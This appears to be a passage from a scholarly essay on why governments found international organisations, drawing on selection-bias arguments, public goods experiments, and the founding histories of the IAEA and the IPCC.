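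In *Organizational Progeny*, Johnson found that staff of existing organisations had helped to design well over half of a sample of nearly 200 organisations. These tended to have fewer of the mechanisms that governments use to control them. But states may invite staff to help when they already want an independent body, in which case that preference would explain both the staff's involvement and the organisation's independence.

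Datasets of international organisations can also miss a shift towards informal ones. Roger's count of informal organisations, given earlier, rose almost sixfold between 1975 and 2005. A dataset that requires a treaty and a secretariat leaves out nearly all of them, and would also leave out FATF and the IPCC. If governments create fewer formal organisations and more informal ones, such a dataset will suggest that demand for international bodies has fallen when it may have risen.

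For *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni compiled a record of formal international organisations since 1815 and found that more than a third had ceased to exist. In *What Kills International Organisations?* (2021), she found that organisations were more likely to end if they were new, small or lacked central structures, and that external shocks were a leading immediate cause.

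Her findings matter to anyone who studies only surviving organisations. Suppose governments create 50 organisations with strong central staff and 50 without, and that 80 per cent of the first group survive but only 50 per cent of the second. A later researcher would find 40 centralised organisations and 25 others, so about 62 per cent of the survivors would be centralised, although the founders chose the two forms equally often. Hooghe and colleagues partly avoid this error by scoring organisations until they close, but they chose major organisations, which excludes many that never grew.

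### Organisations that nobody founded

All these datasets omit an even larger group, the organisations that governments considered but never created. Suppose governments face 100 problems, and the temptation to cheat is severe in 50 and mild in the other 50. They create organisations for 10 of the severe problems and 30 of the mild ones. Eight of the 10 organisations for severe problems get inspectors, but only three of the 30 for mild problems do.

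A researcher with data on the 40 organisations would find inspectors in 80 per cent of those for severe problems and 10 per cent of those for mild ones, and would reasonably conclude that states fit the design to the problem. But governments founded an organisation for only 20 per cent of the severe problems, compared with 60 per cent of the mild ones, because the same temptation that makes inspectors useful also made agreement less likely. The functional theory would therefore predict the form of organisations correctly but would be a poor guide to whether they exist.

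Koremenos and colleagues recognised in 2001 that studying only institutions that states had created might bias their results. A random sample of treaties does not remove this bias, because every treaty in it came from a successful negotiation. To measure the bias, researchers would need a list of problems drawn up without regard to whether states had acted on them. Such a list is hard to make, since problems that governments never discussed leave few records.

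Better data on failed proposals would still not show whose purposes a design serves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in states without nuclear weapons but not in the five states it recognises as having them. This fits the functional theory, which predicts inspections where a state might secretly build a bomb. It also suits five powerful states that want to remain the only ones with bombs. Koremenos allows for this in her theory by expecting powerful states to impose one-sided monitoring in some cases. Researchers can record which states are inspected, but they would code the treaty the same way whether its drafters mainly wanted to make everyone safer or to protect their own lead.

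## Experiments on how people choose institutions

Experimenters can count the institutions that people reject as well as those they create, whereas a dataset of treaties leaves out the rejected ones. They can also change one condition while keeping the others fixed. Most of the laboratory work uses public goods games, in which each player receives some money and can contribute it to a shared fund. Each player earns most by keeping the money, but the group earns most if everyone contributes.

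### Moving to a community that punishes

In 2006 Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to live under a threat of punishment. They put 84 players into seven groups of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each player chose one of two communities. In both, players received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among that community's members, so in a community of 12 a player who gave one token got back about 0.13 tokens. In one community, members could then see what the others had given and pay to reward or punish them. Each token spent on punishment cost its target three.

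In the first round, 37 per cent of players chose the community with punishment. Its members contributed more than those in the other community but earned less, because punishment destroyed so many tokens. By the last round, 93 per cent had chosen it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average, against 3.2 in the other community, and earned 51.4 tokens against 41.9.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 players in seven European cities. In five cities, the results met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players ended up in the community with punishment, and in Oxford and Warsaw its earnings advantage was small enough to be due to chance. In all seven cities, most players chose punishment in the first round, before it raised their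 earnings. Some may have foreseen its benefits, as founders do in the functional theory, instead of learning about them from experience.

The players had an easier choice than most governments, because each community shared its pot only among its own members. A player who avoided punishment by staying out of a community also gave up its benefits, as a country outside the International Monetary Fund gives up its loans. The experimenters had set up both communities in advance, so the results are better evidence of why states join organisations than of why they found them.

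The players had to punish each other themselves, as Keohane says the members of a regime must. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found that players in many parts of the world also punished those who had contributed generously. States may therefore have reason to let a central body decide who has broken the rules, even if they do the punishing themselves.

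### Founding a body that binds its members

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) gave players the harder task of founding an institution that also benefited outsiders. Groups of four played 20 rounds at the University of Amsterdam. Each player had 20 points, and every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would make its members contribute all their points. The willing players then voted on whether to form it, and a single vote against was enough to stop it. The organisation's members split its cost of 2 points.

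The table shows what each player earns if outsiders contribute nothing.

| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Three players who care only about their own earnings should found the organisation, since each would earn 23.3 instead of 20. But when exactly three were willing, they approved it only 23 per cent of the time. When all four were willing, they approved it 69 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent in the last five rounds. Overall, 43 per cent of attempts produced an organisation, and 83 per cent of those organisations included everyone.

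In a second version, each point contributed returned 0.65 points to each of the four players, so even a two-member organisation would have benefited its members. Players formed organisations more often, in 61 per cent of attempts, but most still included all four players. The option to found an organisation more than doubled average contributions in the first version, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the second, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, which may be due to chance.

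Kosfeld and colleagues conclude that players turned down profitable organisations because they disliked the unfairness of letting someone else free-ride. This resembles the concern with relative gains that Mearsheimer attributes to states, though the players had no reason to fear that the outsider would use the points against them. Some players may also have voted against a three-member organisation as a tactic, hoping that the fourth player would join next time, since the same four people met for 20 rounds.

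Either motive makes it harder for a few states to provide a benefit that others enjoy without contributing, which Snidal thought they could do. Kosfeld and colleagues see a parallel in the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty that the United States rejected in 2001. Australia's environment minister said at the time that he did not think the treaty would succeed without the Americans.

### Knowing where the danger lies

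Some harms may arrive suddenly once the world crosses a threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied how groups respond to such a danger. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

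If all ten students buy 15 chips, each pays €6, receives €7.50 and avoids the loss. If one student buys none instead, that student saves €6 but loses €15.75, because the group misses the threshold and receives less from its chips. Nobody gains by cheating alone, so the known threshold turns an enforcement problem into a coordination problem.

Eight of the ten groups that played this version succeeded. In each of the other two, one student gave far less than promised. In a second version, the loss was a random amount between €10 and €20, and all ten groups succeeded. In a third version, the loss was again €15 but the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, and all ten groups failed. All ten groups also failed in a fourth version, where both the loss and the threshold were uncertain. Students who did not know the threshold still made generous promises. In the third version, they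 pledged an average of 15.8 chips each but bought only 7.7.

To see why they failed, suppose a group has bought 100 chips, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200. Another chip costs €1 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each member. Each member also receives the usual €0.05, so the chip is worth €2 to the whole group, but its buyer gets back only €0.20 and ends up €0.80 worse off.

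The narrower the range, the more each chip reduces the danger. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would succeed when the range was narrower than a certain width and fail when it was wider. At these prices, that width is about 16 chips, where another chip is worth the €1 it costs. The results compared with that calculation below come from Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*.

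| Where the threshold may lie | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip within the range | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 40% |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that reaches 150 | 80% |

In these games the students bought chips only once. Governments can change course as they learn more, so Hurlstone and colleagues ran a game of ten rounds with 240 people in Australia, in groups of six. One set of groups knew that they had to raise $120. The others knew only that the amount was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132.

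With a threshold of $120, 90 per cent of the fully informed groups would have avoided catastrophe, compared with 30 per cent of those that received no warning. The share was 40 per cent with the wide warning and 70 per cent with the narrow one. Each version had only ten groups, so even the difference between 30 and 70 per cent could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the narrow warning increased contributions in the second half of the game. But only two of the ten groups that received it gave the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

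These results suggest that a scientific body helps governments cooperate most when it can say where a dangerous threshold lies, and that more precise estimates of the damage may help less. This conclusion depends partly on the design of the Magdeburg game, where even the smallest possible loss of €10 was worth preventing. If governments doubted that avoiding a danger was worth the cost, better estimates of the damage could change their decisions.

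For climate change, the most useful information may be impossible to obtain. Barrett told Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero, and that science cannot achieve this. If so, a body like the IPCC can inform negotiations but cannot remove the temptation to free ride. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed out. If such restrictions cost a country more than it gains by free riding, it will want to join as long as it expects others to join.

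### What policymakers and citizens prefer

Student players may behave differently from officials. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law* questions whether ordinary people's answers to hypothetical policy problems reveal anything about what real decision-makers would do.

In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues described a trade agreement to 509 students and 92 members of the American policy elite, including former members of Congress and trade negotiators, and asked how likely they would be to join it. Some respondents read that an independent body would promptly punish any country that broke the rules, while others read that the agreement had no formal means of punishment.

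Enforcement made students about 5 percentage points more likely to join the treaty and also made it more attractive to the elites. This supports the functional view that states value enforcement because it makes other states' promises more credible. However, the scenario favoured enforcement by describing punishment as swift, reliable and the same for everyone, whereas real governments may expect a powerful state to escape it.

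The researchers also measured two traits with small games for money. Players who anticipated others' choices well were 11 percentage points more likely to join than those who showed no such foresight. Patience, measured by willingness to wait for a larger prize, made no clear difference to joining. But when the researchers asked students how many countries should take part in the negotiations, the more patient students preferred a larger number, even though they had read that this would make bargaining harder as well as cover more trade. Neither question tested whether patience helps a state keep its promises, as it does in the inspectorate model.

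Elites also considered whether their own country would comply. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and Victor, in *No False Promises* (2017), surveyed 95 American policymakers and other elites and found them less willing to join an agreement if there was a 50 per cent chance that the United States would later break it. This reluctance was just as strong when the agreement had no formal enforcement. The result fits Keohane's argument about reputation, though a sense of obligation would produce the same answers. If governments behave the same way, many avoid promises they expect to break, so high compliance is weak evidence that an organisation's inspectors caused states to comply.

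Governments may also need public support. In 2013 Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve published a survey experiment on climate agreements in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. People preferred agreements that cost less, shared costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small sanction on those that missed their targets. In the United States, changing the design raised support from 29 to 47 per cent. In Putnam's terms, good design can enlarge the win-set, the range of agreements that would win approval at home. The preference for wide membership matches the votes in Amsterdam, where players seldom agreed to bind themselves unless everyone else was bound too.

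### Players with unequal power

In most of these games the players begin with the same resources, which states never do. Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues tested the effect of inequality in a game that Hurlstone and colleagues describe. Six players had ten rounds to reach a known threshold of contributions. In the first three rounds, the software made three players contribute the maximum and the other three nothing, which left the first three poor and the others rich. Once the players could choose for themselves, the rich still gave much less than the poor. In another version, players could announce what they intended to give, and far more groups avoided catastrophe. The rich used their announcements to show that they would make up for what the poor could no longer afford, and the poor trusted them.

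A forum where unequal parties exchange promises can therefore help them share a burden, even if it cannot enforce anything. But the rich players in the experiment lacked the kind of power that Krasner and Gruber write about. They could not choose the rules, decide who took part or threaten to close a market, and despite having more money, they needed the others' help to avoid a loss that would hit everyone.

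The experimenters designed the institutions themselves. They wrote the rules of the punishing community in Gürerk's experiment, and in Amsterdam they fixed the organisation's cost and required every willing player's consent. Players could accept or reject an institution but not bargain over its form, which is where powerful states have most influence. A few players also could not found an institution that left the rest worse off than before. To test this go-it-alone power, an experimenter could give it to two players and see whether they used it, and whether the third then joined an organisation that player would have preferred never to exist.

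## The founding record of the nuclear agency

Governments tried to found an international body for nuclear energy in 1946 and failed, then succeeded in 1957. The technology and the two main rivals were the same both times, so comparing the attempts gives a rough test of how the body's design affected the outcome, though much else changed in between.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal to study how the world might control them. The committee turned to consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had run the wartime bomb laboratory. Their report rejected reliance on inspection, which later became the agency's main method. Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, the agency's official history, quotes the report's conclusion that inspection alone "will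 not be an adequate safeguard" if governments remain free to exploit atomic energy as they like.

The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The Authority would spread these plants among several countries, so that no state would hold most of them if the scheme collapsed. The United States would hand over its plants and bombs in stages.

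President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes the choice largely to Baruch's standing with Congress and conservative opinion. Baruch changed the plan to leave mining and refining to private firms, punish violators swiftly and remove the great powers' Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version also began with a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities, before the United States would have given up much.

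Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal. All states would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. In Putnam's terms, Baruch's proposal was inside the American win-set and Gromyko's was inside the Soviet one, and the two win-sets did not overlap. In December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

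Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to defeat the Baruch Plan. The most general, described in later work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, is that inspection thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. In the earlier model, each state paid a modest fee for the inspectorate. Inspection in 1946 would have been a far greater burden for Moscow, because a list of Soviet nuclear sites was also a list of targets. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that Baruch's first stage required it to show both.

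Neither government wanted an agreement very much. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, and Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, draws on cables from Stalin's files. In November 1946 Foreign Minister Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position because it left out international control, and suggested adding a call for inspection bodies. Stalin agreed. The cables suggest that Moscow made this change to strengthen a weak argument, although anyone who read only the public proposals might have concluded that it was coming to accept inspection. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

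This case is hard to explain with the functional theory. States needed to know what their rivals were doing as much as they ever have, and officials in Washington had described that need in detail, but the states never founded the proposed Atomic Development Authority. A dataset of existing organisations would therefore omit it.

### Eisenhower's smaller offer

President Eisenhower proposed an international nuclear agency in his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb and Stalin had died. The agency would act as a bank. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles, and the agency would lend it out for electricity, medicine and farming. Eisenhower presented the plan as a way to avoid the suspicions that any worldwide system of inspection would arouse. Davenport (2022),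 in *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the agency, notes that the speech did not mention safeguards.

The American motives were mixed, and officials recorded several of them. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential draft from October 1956, credits the speech with countering a successful Soviet propaganda campaign for a ban on nuclear weapons. It also mentions a sincere wish to share the benefits of atomic energy and the hope of diverting nuclear material away from bombs.

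That last aim would have favoured the United States. Suppose one state has 1,000 kg of bomb material, its rival has 100 kg, and each gives 50 kg to the bank. The first is left with 950 kg and the second with 50 kg, so the first state's lead grows from 10:1 to 19:1. According to Davenport, Eisenhower saw an advantage in pressing Moscow to give up material, which would limit its future arsenal. Mearsheimer attributes this reasoning about relative gains to states, and it gave the Soviet Union a good reason to refuse.

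Moscow at first insisted that the powers renounce the use of nuclear weapons before they discussed anything else. In April 1954 it added two objections to the bank: the deposits would be too small to slow the arms race, and power stations would produce new weapons material as a by-product, so spreading them would make matters worse. The second objection was sound. American officials answered that experts could find ways to stop governments diverting material from reactors, and in November they proposed a joint study of the problem. The Americans therefore brought inspection into the talks partly to answer a Soviet argument against the agency.

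The United States had meanwhile decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. It first brought in Britain and Canada, then France, Belgium and South Africa, and later Australia and Portugal. The resulting group of eight included every substantial uranium producer outside the Soviet bloc. Under the group's draft statute, the agency would be established once eight countries had ratified, including three of the five leading nuclear states. The group included four of those five, so it could have founded the agency by itself.

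The Soviet government dropped its demand for a prior ban in November 1954. In July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kg of material. It saw the agency as a source of political influence and scientific contacts, and did not want the United States to dominate peaceful nuclear energy.

This seems to fit Gruber's idea of go-it-alone power only in part. The Americans took away the option of having no agency, but his argument also requires the reluctant state to end up worse off than before, and there is little sign that the Soviet Union did. It had its own reactors, was already helping its allies to build theirs, and could have stayed outside without losing much. Once inside, it also bargained over the terms, asking for close ties to the United Nations and wider membership.

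Experts may also have had some influence. In July 1955 Moscow still wanted a clearing house that would only arrange deals between governments. In late August scientists from six countries met in Geneva to discuss how to detect diversion, and on 1 October the Soviet government accepted an agency with its own inspectors and custody of nuclear material. The State Department thought the Geneva talks might have caused the change. Isidor Rabi, the physicist who led the American delegation, was more cautious. He reported that the Soviet experts had not denied that inspection could work but had shown no enthusiasm for it.

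### Writing the statute

The drafters disagreed most about who would sit on the Board of Governors, which was to run the agency. They considered giving more votes to states that contributed more, but experts advised that nobody could value the contributions fairly. They also considered permanent seats for the countries with the most advanced programmes, until all eight members of the drafting group asked for one. As a compromise, they assigned some seats by nuclear capability and left the others to election. The board still works this way, with 13 seats for states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected ones (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024).

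On other matters the drafters saved time by postponing decisions. Morehead Patterson, the chief American negotiator, wanted a broad constitution that would let the agency settle troublesome details later, including the location of its headquarters. This fits Keohane's argument that a framework makes later agreements easier to reach. Postponing the details also meant that governments signed before they knew how inspection would work.

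In autumn 1955, other UN members complained in the General Assembly about receiving a nearly finished text. The eight then promised a full conference and enlarged their group to twelve by adding Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union. According to the State Department history, another reason for sending the invitations quickly was that Moscow had proposed a similar meeting and Washington did not want the Soviets to take the lead.

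Before the twelve met, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission studied the draft and decided to strengthen its inspection clauses. They regarded the new system as the minimum needed for the United States to supply the agency with material. This is the clearest evidence for the functional theory in the founding papers, because it shows that the agency's main supplier had concluded before the agency existed that it could not rely on recipients' promises of peaceful use unless somebody could check them.

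The countries that would receive nuclear aid objected to inspection. India's delegate, the physicist Homi Bhabha, argued that it would fall on countries that needed help, while those that had built bombs on their own would escape it. Other developing countries warned of "atomic colonialism", and the Soviet Union, which had asked for inspectors a year earlier, took India's side. The final text narrowed the agency's control over the plutonium that a recipient's reactors produced. Recipients could keep what they needed for peaceful work and would deposit only the excess.

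The Wilson Center's *The Cold War, the Developing World, and the Creation of the IAEA*, a summary of Roehrlich's research, describes the IAEA as the first major international organisation that developing countries did much to shape, and reports that the two superpowers at times understood each other strikingly well. The deepest division was often between countries that sold uranium and countries that expected to receive help, so a theory that covers only the superpowers is incomplete.

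*Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) records that seventy states signed the statute on 26 October 1956, after a conference of more than a month. Bechhoefer later wrote in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1959) that the most significant feature of the negotiations was that they succeeded. They succeeded partly because the agency demanded much less than the Baruch Plan and no longer required the superpowers to open their own weapons plants to anyone. This removed the obstacle that Zaidi and Dafoe consider fundamental, though with only two attempts to compare, nobody can say whether it mattered more than Stalin's death or the end of the American monopoly.

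### An inspectorate without inspections

The agency opened in 1957 with little to do. Its fuel bank never became important. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and Britain 20 kg, but most countries that wanted fuel or a reactor got it directly from a supplier government. Thirty years later, Fischer wrote in *Looking back* that Eisenhower had intended four main tasks for the agency, and that by 1957 there was no prospect of it doing any of them soon. Meanwhile, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

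Inspection also developed slowly. The statute, as quoted in the International Information Programs' *International Atomic Energy Agency Fact Sheet*, required the agency to ensure "so far as it is able" that its assistance served no military purpose. The table, which draws mainly on Davenport, shows how long governments took to turn that requirement into substantial inspection powers.

| Year | What changed |
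|---|---|
| 1957 | The agency opens, with the right to inspect projects that it assists or that governments submit to it |
| 1959 | It hires its first inspector |
| 1962 | It carries out its first safeguards inspection |
| 1964–65 | The superpowers help to negotiate guidelines for inspecting all types of reactor |
| 1968 | The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection |
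| 1970 | A committee begins to write the rules for those inspections |
| 1997 | The Additional Protocol offers inspectors more information and access in countries that accept it |

A functional theorist can answer that the founders expected inspection to grow. The American papers of 1955 and 1956 partly support this, since they show officials planning a system of control. But the plan covered only material and help that passed through the agency, and very little did. The functional theory explains the statute's inspection clauses well, but it explains less well why governments founded the agency in the 1950s and then waited until the 1960s and 1970s to use those clauses seriously.

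Even then, members limited what inspectors could learn. The United States wanted the 1970 committee to let the agency check governments' declarations against other sources of information. Members broadly agreed that the agency should verify the declarations, but the guidelines never defined verification and required states to provide only the minimum information. Uranium suppliers got their raw material exempted. Davenport reports that the negotiators thought the threat of exposure, loss of technical help and referral to the Security Council would be enough to deter cheating.

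Events in India, Iraq and Iran showed that this was too hopeful. Two of the agency's inspectors were in India when it tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and one of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the test from the newspapers (Reyes 2024, *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*). India had not joined the treaty, and the reactor that made the plutonium was not under the agency's inspection. Iraq had joined but still ran a secret weapons programme. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's hidden programme in 2002, and the agency's inspectors then confirmed violations. Unlike the inspectorate in the earlier model, the agency's inspectors reliably sped up discovery only where a government had declared its plants.

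### A cartel of two

Coe and Vaynman offer a different explanation for the stronger inspection that came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), they argue that the superpowers colluded, as firms in a cartel do, to keep other states from getting the bomb. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and each had quarrelled with the superpower that led its alliance. Washington and Moscow concluded that the spread of nuclear weapons was weakening their control over their own allies.

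A hypothetical example shows why the superpowers needed each other. Suppose that forcing one state to give up its weapons programme takes 4 units of effort, and that each superpower gains a benefit worth 3 if the state gives up. Neither will act alone, because it would lose 1. If they split the effort equally, each contributes 2 and comes out ahead by 1. Acting together also lets each superpower pressure its own ally without fearing that its rival will exploit the dispute.

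But coercion takes resources. If 30 states could build a bomb and the superpowers have the resources to coerce only five, the other 25 must hold back by choice. Coe and Vaynman therefore combine the cartel with a "grand bargain", in which most states comply voluntarily because of what the treaty offers them, including the expectation that the superpowers will also restrain their neighbours. They find support in a dataset of how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join the treaty or broke it, and conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

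The diplomatic record supports much of this. Davenport writes that Washington put a treaty with Moscow ahead of its plans to share nuclear weapons with European allies, and opposed some of those allies when they asked to inspect themselves. Fischer dates the change to the early 1960s, when stopping the spread of nuclear weapons became a shared aim of the two governments, and says that from 1963 they kept Cold War quarrels out of the agency's meetings.

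In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti agrees that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated but disputes why. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany, and to the growing equality between the two arsenals, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe. Cooperation also had limits. When Washington needed Pakistan's help, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said of American objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

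Coe and Vaynman's collusion argument explains the later strengthening of the agency better than its founding, because neither superpower made stopping the spread of weapons its main purpose in 1955. If the argument is right, inspection should weaken when the great powers stop cooperating. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that rivalry between the United States, China and Russia is already eroding the system.

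### Technology in return for restraint

Most members did not join the agency for its inspections. In *Roundtable Review 15-24* (Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues, 2024), the historian Melina Antonia Buns sums up Roehrlich's argument that technical help was the agency's "selling point". This help attracted a wide membership, which gave inspectors more countries to work in. On this reading, promoting nuclear technology and controlling it depended on each other.

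The exchange is functional in form because each side gets something it values, but it was lopsided from the start. Unlike safeguards, technical help relies on voluntary payments, so the part of the bargain that the poorer members wanted most has been easier to cut.

Spreading nuclear technology may also have been dangerous. Fischer quotes a British critic who wrote in 1966 that "only a social psychologist could hope to explain" why nuclear powers would spread the industry that makes bombs. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this worry in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). They found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they had received agency help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel. A government that already wanted a bomb would have had good reason to ask for such help, so the help may not have caused the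 pursuit. Either way, the finding is evidence against the idea that technical help reliably discouraged states from seeking weapons.

Fischer's defence is that nuclear technology was going to spread anyway and that the United States could choose only whether to attach controls to it. Dulles made the same argument to the Senate. The argument is persuasive about the long run, but supplier governments did decide how fast the technology spread and who got it first.

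### Congress and industry

American domestic politics shaped the failure of the Baruch Plan in 1946 more visibly than the successful founding of the agency in 1957. While the plan was taking shape, Congress was fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy at home. Republicans and conservatives tended to side with the military, which also opposed international control. Zaidi and Dafoe think that each debate made positions in the other more rigid, and that the domestic fight took up energy scientists might have put into the international plan. The resulting law, the McMahon Act, kept nuclear technology secret even from allies.

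Congress reversed much of this policy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies own reactors and let the government share nuclear technology abroad. American manufacturers now had a reason to want foreign customers, and an international agency might reassure the public that exports were safe. Commercial interest fits the timing of the negotiations, but it explains Atoms for Peace as a policy better than it explains the agency, because companies could and did sell reactors under agreements between Washington and individual buyers. Buns notes that Roehrlich's account leaves out the nuclear industry, so the industry's part in the founding is less well documented than the diplomats'.

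The agency's access still depends on the governments it inspects. Wasil and colleagues note that inspections in Iran continued after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended its cooperation. In November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to check Iran's most highly enriched uranium, last estimated at about 440 kg, for five months.

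## The founding record of the climate bodies

Between 1985 and 1992 governments responded to ozone depletion and climate change. Some industrial chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, which screens out harmful ultraviolet light, and governments agreed to cut them and to restrict trade with countries that refused. They responded to climate change by founding a panel to assess the science, then signing a convention that mostly obliges its members to report. Many of the same governments and officials worked on both problems, which makes the two cases more comparable than most.

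### From Villach to the advisory group

In October 1985 scientists met at Villach in Austria to discuss the greenhouse effect. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental federation, hosted the meeting. The scientists attended as individuals, without instructions from governments. They agreed that the first half of the twenty-first century would bring warming "greater than any in man's history", and suggested a small task force that could start work towards a convention if one proved necessary.

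*Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) traces what the sponsors and the United States did next. Agrawala published a revised version of the history in 1998, and later writers on the panel's origins rely on it heavily. He had worked for the panel as an analyst and drew partly on participants' memories. The order of events is the most reliable part of his account because it rests on dated resolutions.

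UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just seen governments sign the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and wanted to repeat the success. He began consultations on a climate convention and wrote to the American secretary of state, George Shultz, urging the United States to act. Meanwhile, the three sponsors of Villach set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases in July 1986, and each nominated two experts to it.

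The group had little chance of influencing governments. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member of the group who later chaired the IPCC, recalled that it had "no money and no muscle". The group had no duty to report to any government, or even to the governing bodies of its sponsors. A private foundation paid for two workshops in 1987, at which participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala objects that the science could not establish a single threshold for the whole world, and that how much warming to tolerate was a value judgement that scientists had no special authority to make.

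### A compromise in Washington

In 1986 a board of officials from the American agencies concerned with climate discussed Tolba's letter. They disagreed about how serious the problem was and what to do about it. In 1983 the National Research Council had advised waiting for better evidence, while the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had described possible catastrophe. The board agreed to recommend an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The table gives Agrawala's account of why each side could accept this.

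| | What it wanted | What it could hope for from an intergovernmental panel |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | A larger role for government experts | Assessments in which officials took part |
| White House | No expensive action on evidence it considered inconclusive | More time |
| EPA and State Department | A convention, once governments had settled the main scientific disputes | Foreign governments that were readier to negotiate |

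The Department of Energy complained that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. The department also had a rival assessment, which had competed with the Villach workshops for scientists. Department officials had promoted it at Villach with little success, so Agrawala suspects that the complaint came partly from resentment.

The agencies supported the same proposal partly because they expected different things from it. The White House saw the panel as a way to put off a convention, while the State Department saw it as a step towards one. A theory that treats the state as one actor would leave out this difference.

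The United States took its proposal to WMO, where it had great influence as the largest contributor to the UN system. In June 1987 WMO's Executive Council asked its secretary-general to set up an intergovernmental mechanism together with UNEP. This decision came before the 1987 workshops, the large Toronto conference of June 1988 and that summer's heat. The popular explanation that the workshops led to the conference, and that the conference and the heat led to the panel, is therefore wrong. These events may have increased interest in the panel once it existed.

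### Who designed the panel

In *Origin and Design*, Skodvin calls the choice of an intergovernmental body novel and risky, because no earlier scientific assessment on this scale had given governments such a role. She thinks one likely American motive was to gain more control over any discussion of action on climate change. At first, the panel had a working group on responses to climate change, chaired by an American. According to research she cites, the United States used this position to show that its domestic efforts were effective and that further action was not urgent.

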